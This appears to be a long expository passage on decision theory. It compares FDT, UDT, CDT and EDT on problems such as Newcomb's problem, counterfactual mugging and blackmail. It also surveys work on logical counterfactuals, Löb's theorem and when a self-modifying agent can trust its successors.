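Here FDT(x) is the output of the agent's own procedure when it observes x. A CDT agent imagines changing its physical action, while an FDT agent imagines changing this output, along with every copy or prediction that depends on it. A CDT agent also uses the observation to rule out every world in which it would have seen something else, whereas an FDT agent uses it only to identify which output it is choosing. An FDT agent can therefore conclude that with a different output it would never have seen x.

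In this form FDT resembles UDT 1.0, because it chooses a response to one observation at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses whole policies, as UDT 1.1 does, but they use the simpler formula because the two versions differ only in problems with several agents, as far as they know.

FDT still differs from Demski's formulas for UDT, which treat the agent's choice as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that can take either $1 or $100. The agent is almost certain it will take the $1. It believes it would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray disturbed its circuits, in which case it would need a $1,000 check-up. If the agent conditions on its own choice, taking the $100 is evidence of a net loss of $900, so it takes the $1, which confirms its belief about itself. An FDT agent takes the $100, because changing the output of its procedure doesn't cause a cosmic ray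 to strike. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example against EDT, but Soares and Fallenstein warn that a version of UDT that conditions on the agent's policy could have the same kind of problem.

A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows FDT doing better than both standard theories. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take it to the city if she believes it will pay her $1,000 on arrival, and she can tell with 99% accuracy whether it is lying. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once they reach the city, CDT and EDT agents see nothing to gain by paying. They know this about themselves in the desert, so they can't honestly promise to pay. The expected losses are:

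Pay on arrival: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Keep the money: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

An FDT agent compares these two figures even when it is already standing in the city, so it pays.

An FDT agent gives in to some threats. Suppose giving in to a blackmailer costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, and the blackmailer threatens only those who seem likely to pay. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer nine times in 10,000, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses. If the mistake happens more than once in 1,000 times, the agent pays.

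An FDT agent that has received a blackmail letter would not want to follow CDT for an hour, pay, and then change back, because it expects that an agent whose procedure allowed this would attract more blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT is reflectively stable in fair problems "so far as we know". They have looked for counterexamples and found none, which is weaker than a proof.

### Which problems are fair?

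No agent would keep its decision theory in every possible environment, since a mind reader might give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows a different one. Claims that a decision theory is stable therefore apply only to fair decision problems, which reward an agent for what it does or would do, not for how it reasons. In Demski's example, it is fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it could walk another way, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++.

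Demski turns this into a condition on the agent's expectations. Two policies must have the same expected utility if they lead to the same outward behaviour once any self-modifications take effect. Suppose one agent rewrites itself on Monday to refuse blackmail on Tuesday, while another pretends to do the same but would refuse on Tuesday anyway. In a fair problem, the two must do equally well.

Some causal decision theorists say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because CDT agents can't help being CDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor looks only at how many boxes an agent will take. A CDT agent that predictably took one box for some strange reason would get the million too. They also require that the outcome of a fair problem depend only on behaviour in that problem, which rules out a prize for people who would take two boxes in some other game.

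They admit that "fair" is hard to define exactly. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and fines every player who acts as the copy does. The fine depends only on what each player does, but an FDT agent always pays it and a CDT agent may escape. One might say that the CDT agent should face a copy of a CDT agent instead, but nobody has a general method for converting a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another. Without such a method, the claim that FDT does best in all fair problems is hard to test, since a defender could call any counterexample unfair.

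Fair problems also leave out things that real agents would care about. An agent that needs an hour to compare policies but has to act within a minute may have a reason to install a quicker rule, even if both rules would pick the same action. Developers might refuse to run systems with a certain decision theory, however those systems behaved. In either case, a proof about fair problems does not show that the agent would keep its theory.

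### What if the procedure had a different output?

Both UDT and FDT require an agent to consider what would happen if its procedure gave an output that it does not give. This is a logical counterfactual, and it supposes something impossible, because a fixed program cannot return a different answer to the same input, just as 6288 and 1048 cannot add up to 7000. Physics gives some guidance about what would change if a ball rolled left instead of right, but there is no accepted account of what else would change if a piece of mathematics came out differently.

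Schwarz points out that if FDT recommended taking two boxes, every FDT agent in history would have taken two boxes. To compare its options, an agent needs a way to calculate the probability of each outcome in such a world, and FDT does not provide one.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the gap by assuming that the agent already has a graph showing which things depend on the output of its procedure. Statisticians have methods for inferring causal graphs from observations and experiments, but no such method exists for graphs of this wider kind. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding one "perhaps the largest open problem" for FDT. They are hopeful because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and people have a rough sense of when someone is predicting them. But a mathematician doing this doesn't yet know that the supposition is impossible, whereas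 an agent that has worked out what it will do already knows that doing anything else is impossible.

Soares and Fallenstein list some difficulties in drawing the graph. The agent might have to recognise its own algorithm written in another programming language or in deliberately obscured code. Its opponent might do the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Other agents might rely on a crude model of it that shares none of its code. In each case, changing the agent's output should change something else, but it isn't clear how much.

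They also describe an algorithm that does without the graph. Proof-based UDT treats the whole environment as a program, E, that contains the agent's program, A. It then searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome, go through the policies one at a time.
3. Return the first policy for which there is a proof that "if A outputs this policy, then E produces this outcome".
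4. If no proof exists for any outcome and policy, return the first policy on the list.

Suppose for simplicity that the agent in retro blackmail cannot rewrite itself. The possible outcomes are then $0, −$100 million and −$150 million. The algorithm starts with $0 and finds no proof that paying leads to it. It does find a proof that refusing leads to it, because the researcher's prediction runs the same program, so an agent that refuses never receives a threat. The algorithm therefore returns "refuse". It doesn't need to be told where its copies are in the environment, because the proof identifies them.

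The algorithm can't run, because it would need to know whether a proof exists even when a search for one would never finish. Soares and Fallenstein accept this, since they want a definition of the best policy, not a practical program. More seriously, the algorithm can give the wrong answer about very simple agents.

Suppose an agent A can output High, Med or Low, for which its environment E would produce 3, 2 and 1, but A's only instruction is to output Low. Peano arithmetic proves that A never outputs Med. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so arithmetic also proves "if A outputs Med, then E produces 3". If the algorithm checks Med before High, it finds this proof and reports that Med is the best policy. The statement is true only because A never outputs Med, which would have earned 2.

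This does not happen when the algorithm evaluates itself. Suppose there were a proof in arithmetic that the algorithm never returns Med, the first policy it checks. Then there would also be a proof that returning Med leads to the best outcome, so the algorithm would return Med and the first proof would be wrong. As long as arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the algorithm reliably finds the best policy for itself among those with a provable outcome. But this result relies on a peculiarity of self-reference. We still don't know what it means to ask what would have happened if the simple agent had chosen High, and they wonder whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

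They also describe a game in which the algorithm's predictive power works against it. A person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the person perfectly. The person has heard this and writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee it and settle for 1. The agent writes 1, so the person gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

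### Starting with bad beliefs

An updateless agent acts on the commitments it would have made at the start, when it knew least. If its initial beliefs were poor, it may keep acting on them after it has learned better. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging the agent began 95% sure of heads, although the coin was fair. It would value paying at 0.95 × (−$10) + 0.05 × $100 = −$4.50 and refuse, giving up a policy with an expected value of $45.

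Demski thinks this problem is severe for any agent with limited computing power. Such an agent is uncertain both about the world and about the results of calculations it hasn't done. Before it has had time to think, its beliefs about those results can be almost anything, and commitments based on them would be more or less arbitrary.

A variant of counterfactual mugging suggests a solution. Omega now uses a biased coin, and the agent considers every degree of bias equally likely. Before the real toss, Omega shows the agent 20 practice tosses. Suppose they all land heads, so the agent's probability of heads on the next toss is 21/22. The right choice for the agent depends on how Omega decides whether to pay out on tails.

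If Omega considers only what the agent would have done after seeing those same practice tosses, the expected value of paying is (21/22) × (−$10) + (1/22) × $100 = −$5, so the agent should refuse. In general, it should pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. But if Omega instead averages over what the agent would have done after every possible series of practice tosses, paying after any one series raises the agent's chance of getting the $100 in all the others, so the agent should pay even after 20 heads. UDT 1.1 refuses in the first case and pays in the second. The agent behaves as if it had learned from the practice tosses exactly when Omega takes them into account.

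Demski hopes that an agent could treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, and act on them unless it has a good reason not to. Nobody has yet shown how to build such an agent. One obstacle is that a policy would have to assign an action to every complete set of beliefs the agent might come to hold, and a description of those beliefs is far larger than anything the agent can assign a probability to.

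The agent could also think for a while before it fixes its policy, but this can make it miss out on rewards. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a long calculation whose answer, as far as the agent can tell at first, is equally likely to be odd or even. An agent that finishes the calculation before fixing its policy, and finds that it has to pay, will refuse. If Omega predicts this, the agent also gets nothing in similar deals where the answer would have favoured it. The more an agent learns before it becomes updateless, the more it resembles Son-of-CDT, which handles only the problems that begin after its cutoff.

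### Two recent approaches

Infra-Bayesianism offers a different answer to the problem of bad initial beliefs. An infra-Bayesian agent can keep a set of descriptions of the world without assigning a probability to each, and choose the policy whose expected value is highest in the worst case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working example of an agent that learns this way.

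In one experiment, each agent repeatedly chose between two options, one of which gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the option that gave rewards more often also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. Aryal and colleagues measured each agent's shortfall against the best policy for its world. When 99% of worlds were risky, an ordinary Bayesian agent that believed only 1% were had a median shortfall of 609.6, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky and the Bayesian agent knew this, its shortfall was 0.4 and the infra-Bayesian agent's was 39.6. Planning for the worst case protects an agent from a badly wrong prior, but makes it do much worse than a Bayesian agent whose prior is right.

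The infra-Bayesian learning rule also resembles policy selection. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent still counts the value of its policy in those possibilities. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that had seen heads would still count the $50 (0.5 × $100) that a policy of paying earns on tails, and would therefore pay. Aryal and colleagues didn't test that problem, but they tested Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10. The agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy.

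This result doesn't solve the problem of logical counterfactuals. The programmers gave the agent the full table of payoffs, the predictor's accuracy, and a formula for how the prediction depends on its policy. It had nothing left to learn or be uncertain about, so any method that compared policies by expected value would have done as well. The agent also handles only simple repeated choices with a limited number of outcomes, and it never builds a successor.

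In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, the statistician Sjölander (2026) replaces the impossible supposition with an ordinary causal one. Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who can change which decision theory a whole population follows, for instance through education, and asks which theory would give people the highest average utility. The agent's decision theory becomes a variable in a causal model that may affect both the agent's choice and the prediction.

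In Newcomb's problem, let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing if a population follows CDT instead of EDT. Compared with following EDT, following CDT gains the population $1,000 for certain but loses it Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so CDT does better only if Δ is below 0.001. EDT therefore wins easily if the predictor can detect a change of theory at all well, though CDT wins if the predictor relies only on things that the change doesn't affect, such as age and education.

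Designers choosing a decision theory for a new AI system are in much the same position as Sjölander's policy-maker, and they can answer this question without logical counterfactuals. But an agent that is already running needs a rule for its own choices. Sjölander proposes personal decision theory, which tells an agent to pick the act with the best expected effect on its own utility rather than on a population's average. This does at least as well as any other theory if agents judge those effects correctly and their decision theory affects their utility only through what they do. A predictor that responds to the agent's theory violates the second condition. An agent following personal decision theory then takes two boxes, as a CDT agent does, and would have the same reason as a CDT agent to replace its theory before the predictor arrived.

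## Can an agent trust a successor it cannot predict?

An agent that follows UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy at once, so it never has to rely on a decision it hasn't made yet. Agents with limited computing power can't do this, so they have to leave some of their thinking until later or hand it to a successor that thinks better. An agent building such a successor has to approve it based on general facts about how it reasons, much as Deep Blue's programmers expected their program to win though they couldn't predict its moves. Researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection.

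The same problem arises for an agent that simply keeps learning. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that such an agent may end up much smarter than its past self, and that its future self is "just another part of the environment" it has to reason about. If an agent has no motive to remove a property from itself or its successors, the property tiles, meaning it repeats over time like tiles across a floor.

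### Acting only on proof

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only on what they can prove. In a simplified version, Agent 1 runs a chemical plant and may take an action only if it has a proof that the action is safe. The proof must be in a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules of inference that includes ordinary arithmetic. Agent 1 wants to hand the plant over to Agent 2, which follows the same rule and also uses T, but is much faster and will find proofs that Agent 1 never would.

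Handing over the plant is itself an action, so Agent 1 needs a proof that it is safe. It reasons as follows:

1. If Agent 2 opens valve n, it has found a proof in T that opening valve n is safe.
2. If T proves that opening valve n is safe, then opening valve n is safe.
3. So if Agent 2 opens valve n, opening valve n is safe.

Vingean reflection requires this kind of reasoning, in which Agent 1 doesn't need to know which valves Agent 2 will open. Agent 1 can establish step 1 by reading Agent 2's code. Step 2 is the claim that T's proofs about valves are reliable, and Agent 1 has to prove it in T because it uses no other system.

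Let S(n) mean "opening valve n is safe", and let □P mean "T proves P". Agent 1 needs T to prove the following for every valve:

□S(n) → S(n)

Anyone who relies on T would presumably accept this. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove it only for valves that T can already prove safe.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem applies to any statement P:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

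Suppose valve 7 releases chlorine, and T can prove that opening it is not safe. If T also proved □S(7) → S(7), then by Löb's theorem it would prove that opening valve 7 is safe and contradict itself. A consistent T therefore can't prove step 2 for valve 7. Because of this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, Agent 1 has to reject Agent 2 even if Agent 2 would never open valve 7.

The proof of the theorem needs three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb Conditions:

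- If T proves P, then T proves □P.
- T proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q.
- T proves that if □P, then □□P.

It also needs a statement L that refers to itself and says "if T proves L, then P". Logicians have a standard method for building such statements in arithmetic. Now assume that T proves □P → P. T can then reason like this:

1. Suppose there is a proof of L. Since L amounts to □L → P, there is a proof of □L → P.
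2. By the third condition, there is also a proof of □L.
3. By the second condition, these two proofs combine into a proof of P. So □L → □P.
4. By assumption, □P → P. So □L → P.
5. But □L → P is what L says, so T has now proved L.
6. By the first condition, T proves □L. Together with step 4, this proves P.

If P is the statement 0 = 1, then □P → P means that T never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. So a system that proves its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

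The problem also affects agents that don't write formal proofs. Standard logics of knowledge assume that anything an agent knows is true (□P → P, where □ means "the agent knows"). Standard logics of belief assume that an agent never believes a contradiction. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that both kinds of logic become inconsistent once the agent can form self-referential sentences, and proposes two logics that avoid this. Any such logic has to weaken at least one of the seemingly harmless principles that the proof above relies on.

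### Ways round the obstacle

An agent can trust the proofs of a system weaker than its own. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₅ can prove step 2 for a successor that uses T₄. That successor can approve one that uses T₃, but after five handovers the agent in charge uses T₀ and has no weaker system in the series to pass on. Starting with a stronger system only delays this. An agent whose system includes the same assumption about every system in the series could choose a successor that uses T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, but a million handovers later the agent in charge would again use T₀. Each successor is also able to prove less than its maker, although agents are usually built to be more capable than their makers.

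According to Weaver (2013) in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to produce an endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. But Löb's theorem still applies to each agent, so none can prove that its own proof system is sound.

An agent can also trust its successors too much. Suppose an agent's only goal is that someone eventually presses a button, and each day it can either press the button or leave the job to an identical successor. If every agent could prove that its successor would get the button pressed, every agent would be justified in leaving the job to the next, and nobody would ever press it. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox. It doesn't arise if the goal has a deadline, since the last agent has nobody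 to leave the job to.

Weaver suggests letting the second agent think but not act. Agent 2 would report that it had found a proof that opening valve 3 is safe, and Agent 1 would open the valve. Agent 1 then only has to accept particular conclusions, which Weaver's logic can handle, rather than give Agent 2 general permission to act. The drawback is that some of the code has to stay as it is. For example, a self-modifying machine might be free to improve how it searches for proofs, but not the part that turns its conclusions into actions.

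James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) deals with a program that only has to answer one of two questions. The program accepts successors that are provably safe, but at first it can't prove that it is safe itself. Payor changes the program slightly so that it can trust itself. It is not yet known how far this extends to agents that do more than answer questions.

Some obstacles of this kind remain even if the agent gives up formal proof. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a gate, a program that decides which proposed changes to let through, and shows that no gate can be both reliable and permissive in general. The argument uses programs whose behaviour depends on their own code. For example, a change could run the gate on itself, then do worse than the present version if the gate accepts it and better if the gate rejects it. The gate must then either let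 through a harmful change or turn down a good one.

Guarantees become possible again if the gate only has to evaluate a limited trial. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also settles for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. But an agent that looks only 20 steps ahead may approve a successor that fails at step 21. This problem is similar to that of the nearly perfect agents whose losses grow over time.

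### From proof to expected utility

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't prove that any agent would trust its successors. Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport took this further in 2025 with a set of theorems about UDT, which they describe as mathematical sketches. In their paper, an agent trusts a later decision-maker if it would not prefer to modify that decision-maker, given the chance. The agent doesn't need a proof that the later choice will be safe, and it might even trust a later self that it expects to do badly, if none of the available changes would help.

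The theorems assume that decision problems are fair, and the paper states this condition using the idea of an effective policy. To find the effective policy of a robot that rewires itself on Monday to refuse blackmail on Tuesday, we replace the rewiring with a pretence that looks the same from outside, and replace Tuesday's action with the one that the rewiring would have forced:

| | Original policy | Effective policy |
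|---|---|---|
| Monday | Rewire itself to refuse | Pretend to rewire itself |
| Tuesday | Pay | Refuse |

If the policy contains several self-modifications, we repeat this until none are left. The result, eff(π), behaves as π does without any self-modification. The fairness condition for any two policies π₁ and π₂ is then:

If eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E[U | π* = π₁] = E[U | π* = π₂]

The first theorem says that in fair problems a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself. The proof is short:

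1. Take any self-modifying policy π. Its effective policy, eff(π), contains no self-modification.
2. Working out the effective policy of eff(π) changes nothing, because there is nothing left to replace. So π and eff(π) have the same effective policy.
3. By fairness, π and eff(π) have the same expected utility. So for every policy that modifies the agent, another is just as good and doesn't.

An agent that rates the two equally might still rewrite itself. In the model, every modification also works as intended, whereas a real rewrite might introduce a bug.

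Demski, Hsia and Rapoport also find the theorem unsatisfying because it doesn't cover Vingean reflection. A UDT 1.1 agent makes all its decisions in one calculation, so it never has to trust a decision it can't yet predict.

### Trusting a later choice

UDT 1.0 is more promising because the agent considers one observation at a time and can be uncertain about what it would do after the others. But in cases like the earlier problem with the red and green buttons, the agent can fail to coordinate with itself and so have a reason to modify itself.

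The second theorem avoids this by assuming that whenever some whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. In a fair problem, a UDT 1.0 agent that meets this condition never strictly prefers to modify itself. But Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent trusts its decisions only because we have assumed that it thinks they are good.

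The third theorem reaches the same conclusion from five assumptions about how the agent reasons:

- Limited self-modification: each modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't install a further modification.
- Fine-grained fairness: modifying itself is worth the same to the agent as pretending to, given that it would respond in the new way anyway.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it will choose by the UDT 1.0 rule, though it may not know what the rule will pick.
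- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the later action that looks best when considered separately also belongs to the best combination of actions.
- Faith in joint argmax: the agent expects that leaving the later action to a search for the best combination will turn out at least as well as the best combination it could specify now.

Suppose the robot is considering on Monday whether to rewire itself. Fine-grained fairness implies that rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and refusing on Tuesday anyway. That can't be worth more than the best combination of a Monday action and a Tuesday action. Faith in joint argmax means the robot expects to do at least as well if it takes the best Monday action and leaves Tuesday's action to the search. The robot can conclude from action coordination and knowledge of its own procedure that it will do what the search would pick even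 without rewiring, so it has no reason to rewire itself.

This argument is Vingean because the robot doesn't need to know what it will do on Tuesday. But faith in joint argmax is a very strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and say it almost violates the requirement the theorem was meant to meet.

Suppose a chess program faces a position it hasn't analysed yet. It estimates a 90% chance that its analysis will tell it to attack, in which case it expects to win 70% of the time. Otherwise it will defend and expects to win 50% of the time, because it defends only when the position is bad. If it leaves the choice to its analysis, its overall chance of winning is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%. But UDT 1.0 assigns a 70% chance of winning to a modification that forces the program to attack, because attacking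 is a sign of a good position. The program would therefore rewrite itself to attack, which would lower its chance of winning whenever it ought to defend.

Faith in joint argmax rules this case out by requiring the program to expect at least 70% from its own analysis. But a weighted average of 70% and 50% can reach 70% only if the program is already certain that it will attack. More generally, if the agent's probabilities are consistent and the other assumptions hold, it must be certain that its later choice will be one of the options it now rates highest, which leaves it little uncertainty about what it will choose.

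Action coordination is also a strong assumption, since it excludes the button problem. A fourth theorem, proved in an appendix, replaces the last two assumptions with similar ones. The agent must expect its later choice to do at least as well as the best single action, even given what it does elsewhere. It must also be certain that learning what it would do in one situation would not change the best choice in another. Demski and colleagues prefer the third theorem.

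They expect later work can relax the limit on self-modification, but not remove it. An agent that learns from experience can't find out how good a permanent change is, because it would never finish observing the consequences.

### Agents that can predict each other

The third theorem also requires an agent to have expectations about its own expectations, which can lead to paradoxes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes two programs that play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they don't. If each program tries to predict the other by running its code, neither finishes. Unlimited computing power doesn't help, because if both could predict perfectly, whichever was about to lose would switch.

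Fallenstein and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query about other programs that use the same device. A program can query whether some program M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but may answer at random if the two are equal. Consider a program that queries whether it will itself return 1 with a probability above one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that there is an oracle that answers every such query consistently.

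An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. The agent writes a program that returns 1 with this probability:

(u(action 1) − u(action 0) + 1) / 2 = (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375

It then queries the oracle on whether this probability is above one half. The oracle returns "no", so the agent takes action 0. The method still works if the payoffs depend on other agents that also use it. Such agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

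These agents use a reflective oracle and follow causal decision theory (CDT), so in the prisoner's dilemma they defect even against copies of themselves. The oracle improves their predictions but doesn't give them a reason to cooperate. It also removes the gap in ability that makes Vingean reflection difficult, because any agent with the oracle can find out how likely any other agent is to take each action. No one could build an oracle that works exactly. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), some reflective oracles are limit computable, which means a program can approach the right answers through repeated guesses, but there may be no way to tell when it has reached them.

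That paper also discusses Self-AIXI, an idealised agent with beliefs about which policy it is following. Researchers have combined it with reflective oracles, but it still models itself separately from the world, so it wouldn't consider that something in the world might contain a copy of it or change its code.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies whether an ideal predictor with such an oracle can match a strategy that predicts only part of what will happen, such as every second digit of a sequence. The standard version of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, can fail to learn even simple patterns of this kind, but Kusum obtains guarantees for the version with an oracle. Partial prediction is useful for judging a successor, because an agent might be able to tell that its successor will never open valve 7 without being able to predict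 anything else it does. Kusum's result covers only prediction, though, not which successor an agent should choose.

### Beliefs about unfinished calculations

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is meant for reasoners with limited computing power. A traditional test counts an agent's beliefs as irrational if the agent would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose it money. This test is too strict for an agent that hasn't worked out whether some large number is prime, since a bookmaker who has done the division can always win money from it. A logical inductor gives each statement a price between 0 and 1, which works like a probability, and revises its prices as it calculates. It only has to meet a weaker standard, which is that no betting strategy simple enough to describe and compute can make unlimited profits from it at limited risk.

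Logical inductors can form reasonable beliefs about their own beliefs, which the third theorem requires. But they may make mistakes along the way, including being certain of something false, as long as no simple strategy can keep profiting from them. This is a weak guarantee for an agent that can rewrite itself, since a single bad rewrite might be permanent.

Logical induction also doesn't provide a suitable form of UDT, partly because a statement describing all of the agent's beliefs is too long for a logical inductor to price. Sam Eisenstat proposed setting the prices of these long statements so that the agent's beliefs change each day as they would if it learned its new price list. For example, if a statement's price is 0.6 today and the agent thinks tomorrow's price will be either 0.9 or 0.3, it must consider these equally likely, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

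However, an agent could satisfy this rule by being certain that its prices will never change. It would then regard every change of mind as impossible until it happened. Demski and colleagues therefore think the proposal needs further conditions. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier tried to combine UDT with logical induction, but Demski considers the resulting version poor, and they proved no theorem about trust.

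### Results since March 2025

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken the third theorem's most demanding assumption. It first supposes that the agent underestimates its later choice by at most ε. The agent can then prefer a self-modification by at most ε, because the error doesn't grow in the other steps of the proof. The paper then considers an agent that faces the same choices repeatedly and learns from the rewards. Under further assumptions, the average error falls towards zero, and so does the average appeal of self-modification.

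An agent's average error can approach zero even if it never stops making errors. If it makes an error of size 1 in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, its average error after 10,000 rounds is only 0.0005. But it may make another in round 100,000, and if that error leads it to install a bad successor, its earlier accuracy won't undo the damage.

One version of the result also assumes that what the agent does in one situation is no evidence about what it does in another. This fits badly with UDT, which is meant for cases where one procedure makes both choices. Another version drops that assumption but requires the agent to try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often. The agent can do this without permanently changing itself. It can pretend to modify itself and then act as the modified agent would, which in a fair problem has the same value. But this only works if the same situations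 keep coming back with stable average rewards, and an agent that builds a powerful successor may get only one try.

The theorem covers changes to one response at a time, in an agent that keeps the same system of beliefs. It doesn't yet apply to a successor with its own logical inductor, which would have different prices. This gap is important because a successor that thinks better than its maker will presumably have different beliefs.

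Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) describe Garrabrant's suggestion to improve the theorems by letting separate runs of a UDT agent communicate. In a problem like the one with the buttons, a message saying "I will press green" might be enough for the runs to coordinate. Demski used the AI model Claude 4 to help work out the details, starting from an informal proof sketch that turned out to be wrong. In *Understanding Trust project update*, he calls the resulting paper, *Communication & Trust*, an incremental improvement.

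Abram Demski now studies when one logical inductor should trust another, according to the page about him from MATS, a research training programme. One inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy, and the other the progress of AI. His work addresses the case that the earlier theorems leave out, in which the two inductors have different beliefs.

None of these results applies directly to the language models that now help build their own successors. Pu and colleagues point out that if an update changes the procedure that selects successors, developers have to recheck any guarantee they established for the old procedure.

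## Is a decision theory better for endorsing itself?

CDT and EDT agents can have reason to replace their decision theories, while FDT and UDT agents seem to have no such reason in fair problems. Some people conclude that CDT and EDT are wrong about what it is rational to do. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A correct theory of rational choice would never advise an agent to abandon it.
2. CDT and EDT sometimes advise agents to abandon them.
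3. So neither CDT nor EDT is correct.

"Decision theory" can mean a procedure that an agent runs to make choices, or a standard for judging whether a choice was rational, however the agent arrived at it. The argument depends on which is meant. When CDT recommends that an agent install a procedure that takes one box, the standard doesn't change, because taking one box is still a mistake according to CDT. Premise 2 is true of CDT as a procedure, so the argument needs premise 1 to be true of procedures too, which causal decision theorists deny.

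### When it pays to become irrational

Causal decision theorists and their critics agree that you should commit in advance to taking one box if you get the chance, as Yudkowsky acknowledges in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*.

Burgess, in *The Newcomb problem* (2004), explains how this fits with taking both boxes. He divides the problem into two stages. In the first, before the predictor has gathered the information it will use, you can still influence whether the million goes into the box, and you should do so by committing yourself to one box. In the second, you can no longer influence it, and your evidence favours taking both.

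A puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka has a similar structure. A billionaire will give you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you will have the money before it is time to drink. You have an excellent reason to form the intention, but by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink. Burgess (2012) argues in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* that both problems show you can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it. A person who sees this may be unable to form the intention, because they know they would change their mind. A program that can rewrite its own code could install an instruction to drink.

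The philosopher James Joyce gave another defence of CDT in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). He imagines a conversation between Rachel, who took the extra thousand and got nothing else, and Irene, who left it and got a million. Rachel admits that she wishes she were more like Irene, and Irene thinks this settles the argument. Joyce replies that Rachel envies Irene's options, not her choice. Irene was going to get the million whatever she did, so Rachel thinks she should have taken the thousand as well.

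Derek Parfit argued more generally in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that making ourselves irrational may be good advice, and that a theory isn't refuted by implying it. In his example, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man has a drug that will make him completely irrational for a short time, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take it, but what he does under its influence, such as urging the robber to go ahead and shoot, may still be irrational.

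Moral theories can also recommend that people not follow them. Act utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. But MacAskill (2019) points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that someone who decides everything on that basis may seem to be using other people, and may do less good as a result. Philosophers don't usually take this as proof that utilitarianism is false.

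These comparisons show that premise 1 is too strong, but CDT's problem is still worse than utilitarianism's. The utilitarian goes wrong because calculating is slow and other people dislike being the subject of calculations. A CDT agent would still want to replace its procedure even if it had unlimited computing power, accurate beliefs and perfect self-control. Yudkowsky and Soares see an advantage in FDT because its agents already act as they would have committed themselves to act, so they need no drug or binding promise. A causal decision theorist can accept that this is useful and still deny that the resulting acts are rational.

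### If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?

One-boxers can argue that their choice is rational because they end up richer. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replies for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about the million. The box that could have held it was already empty when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

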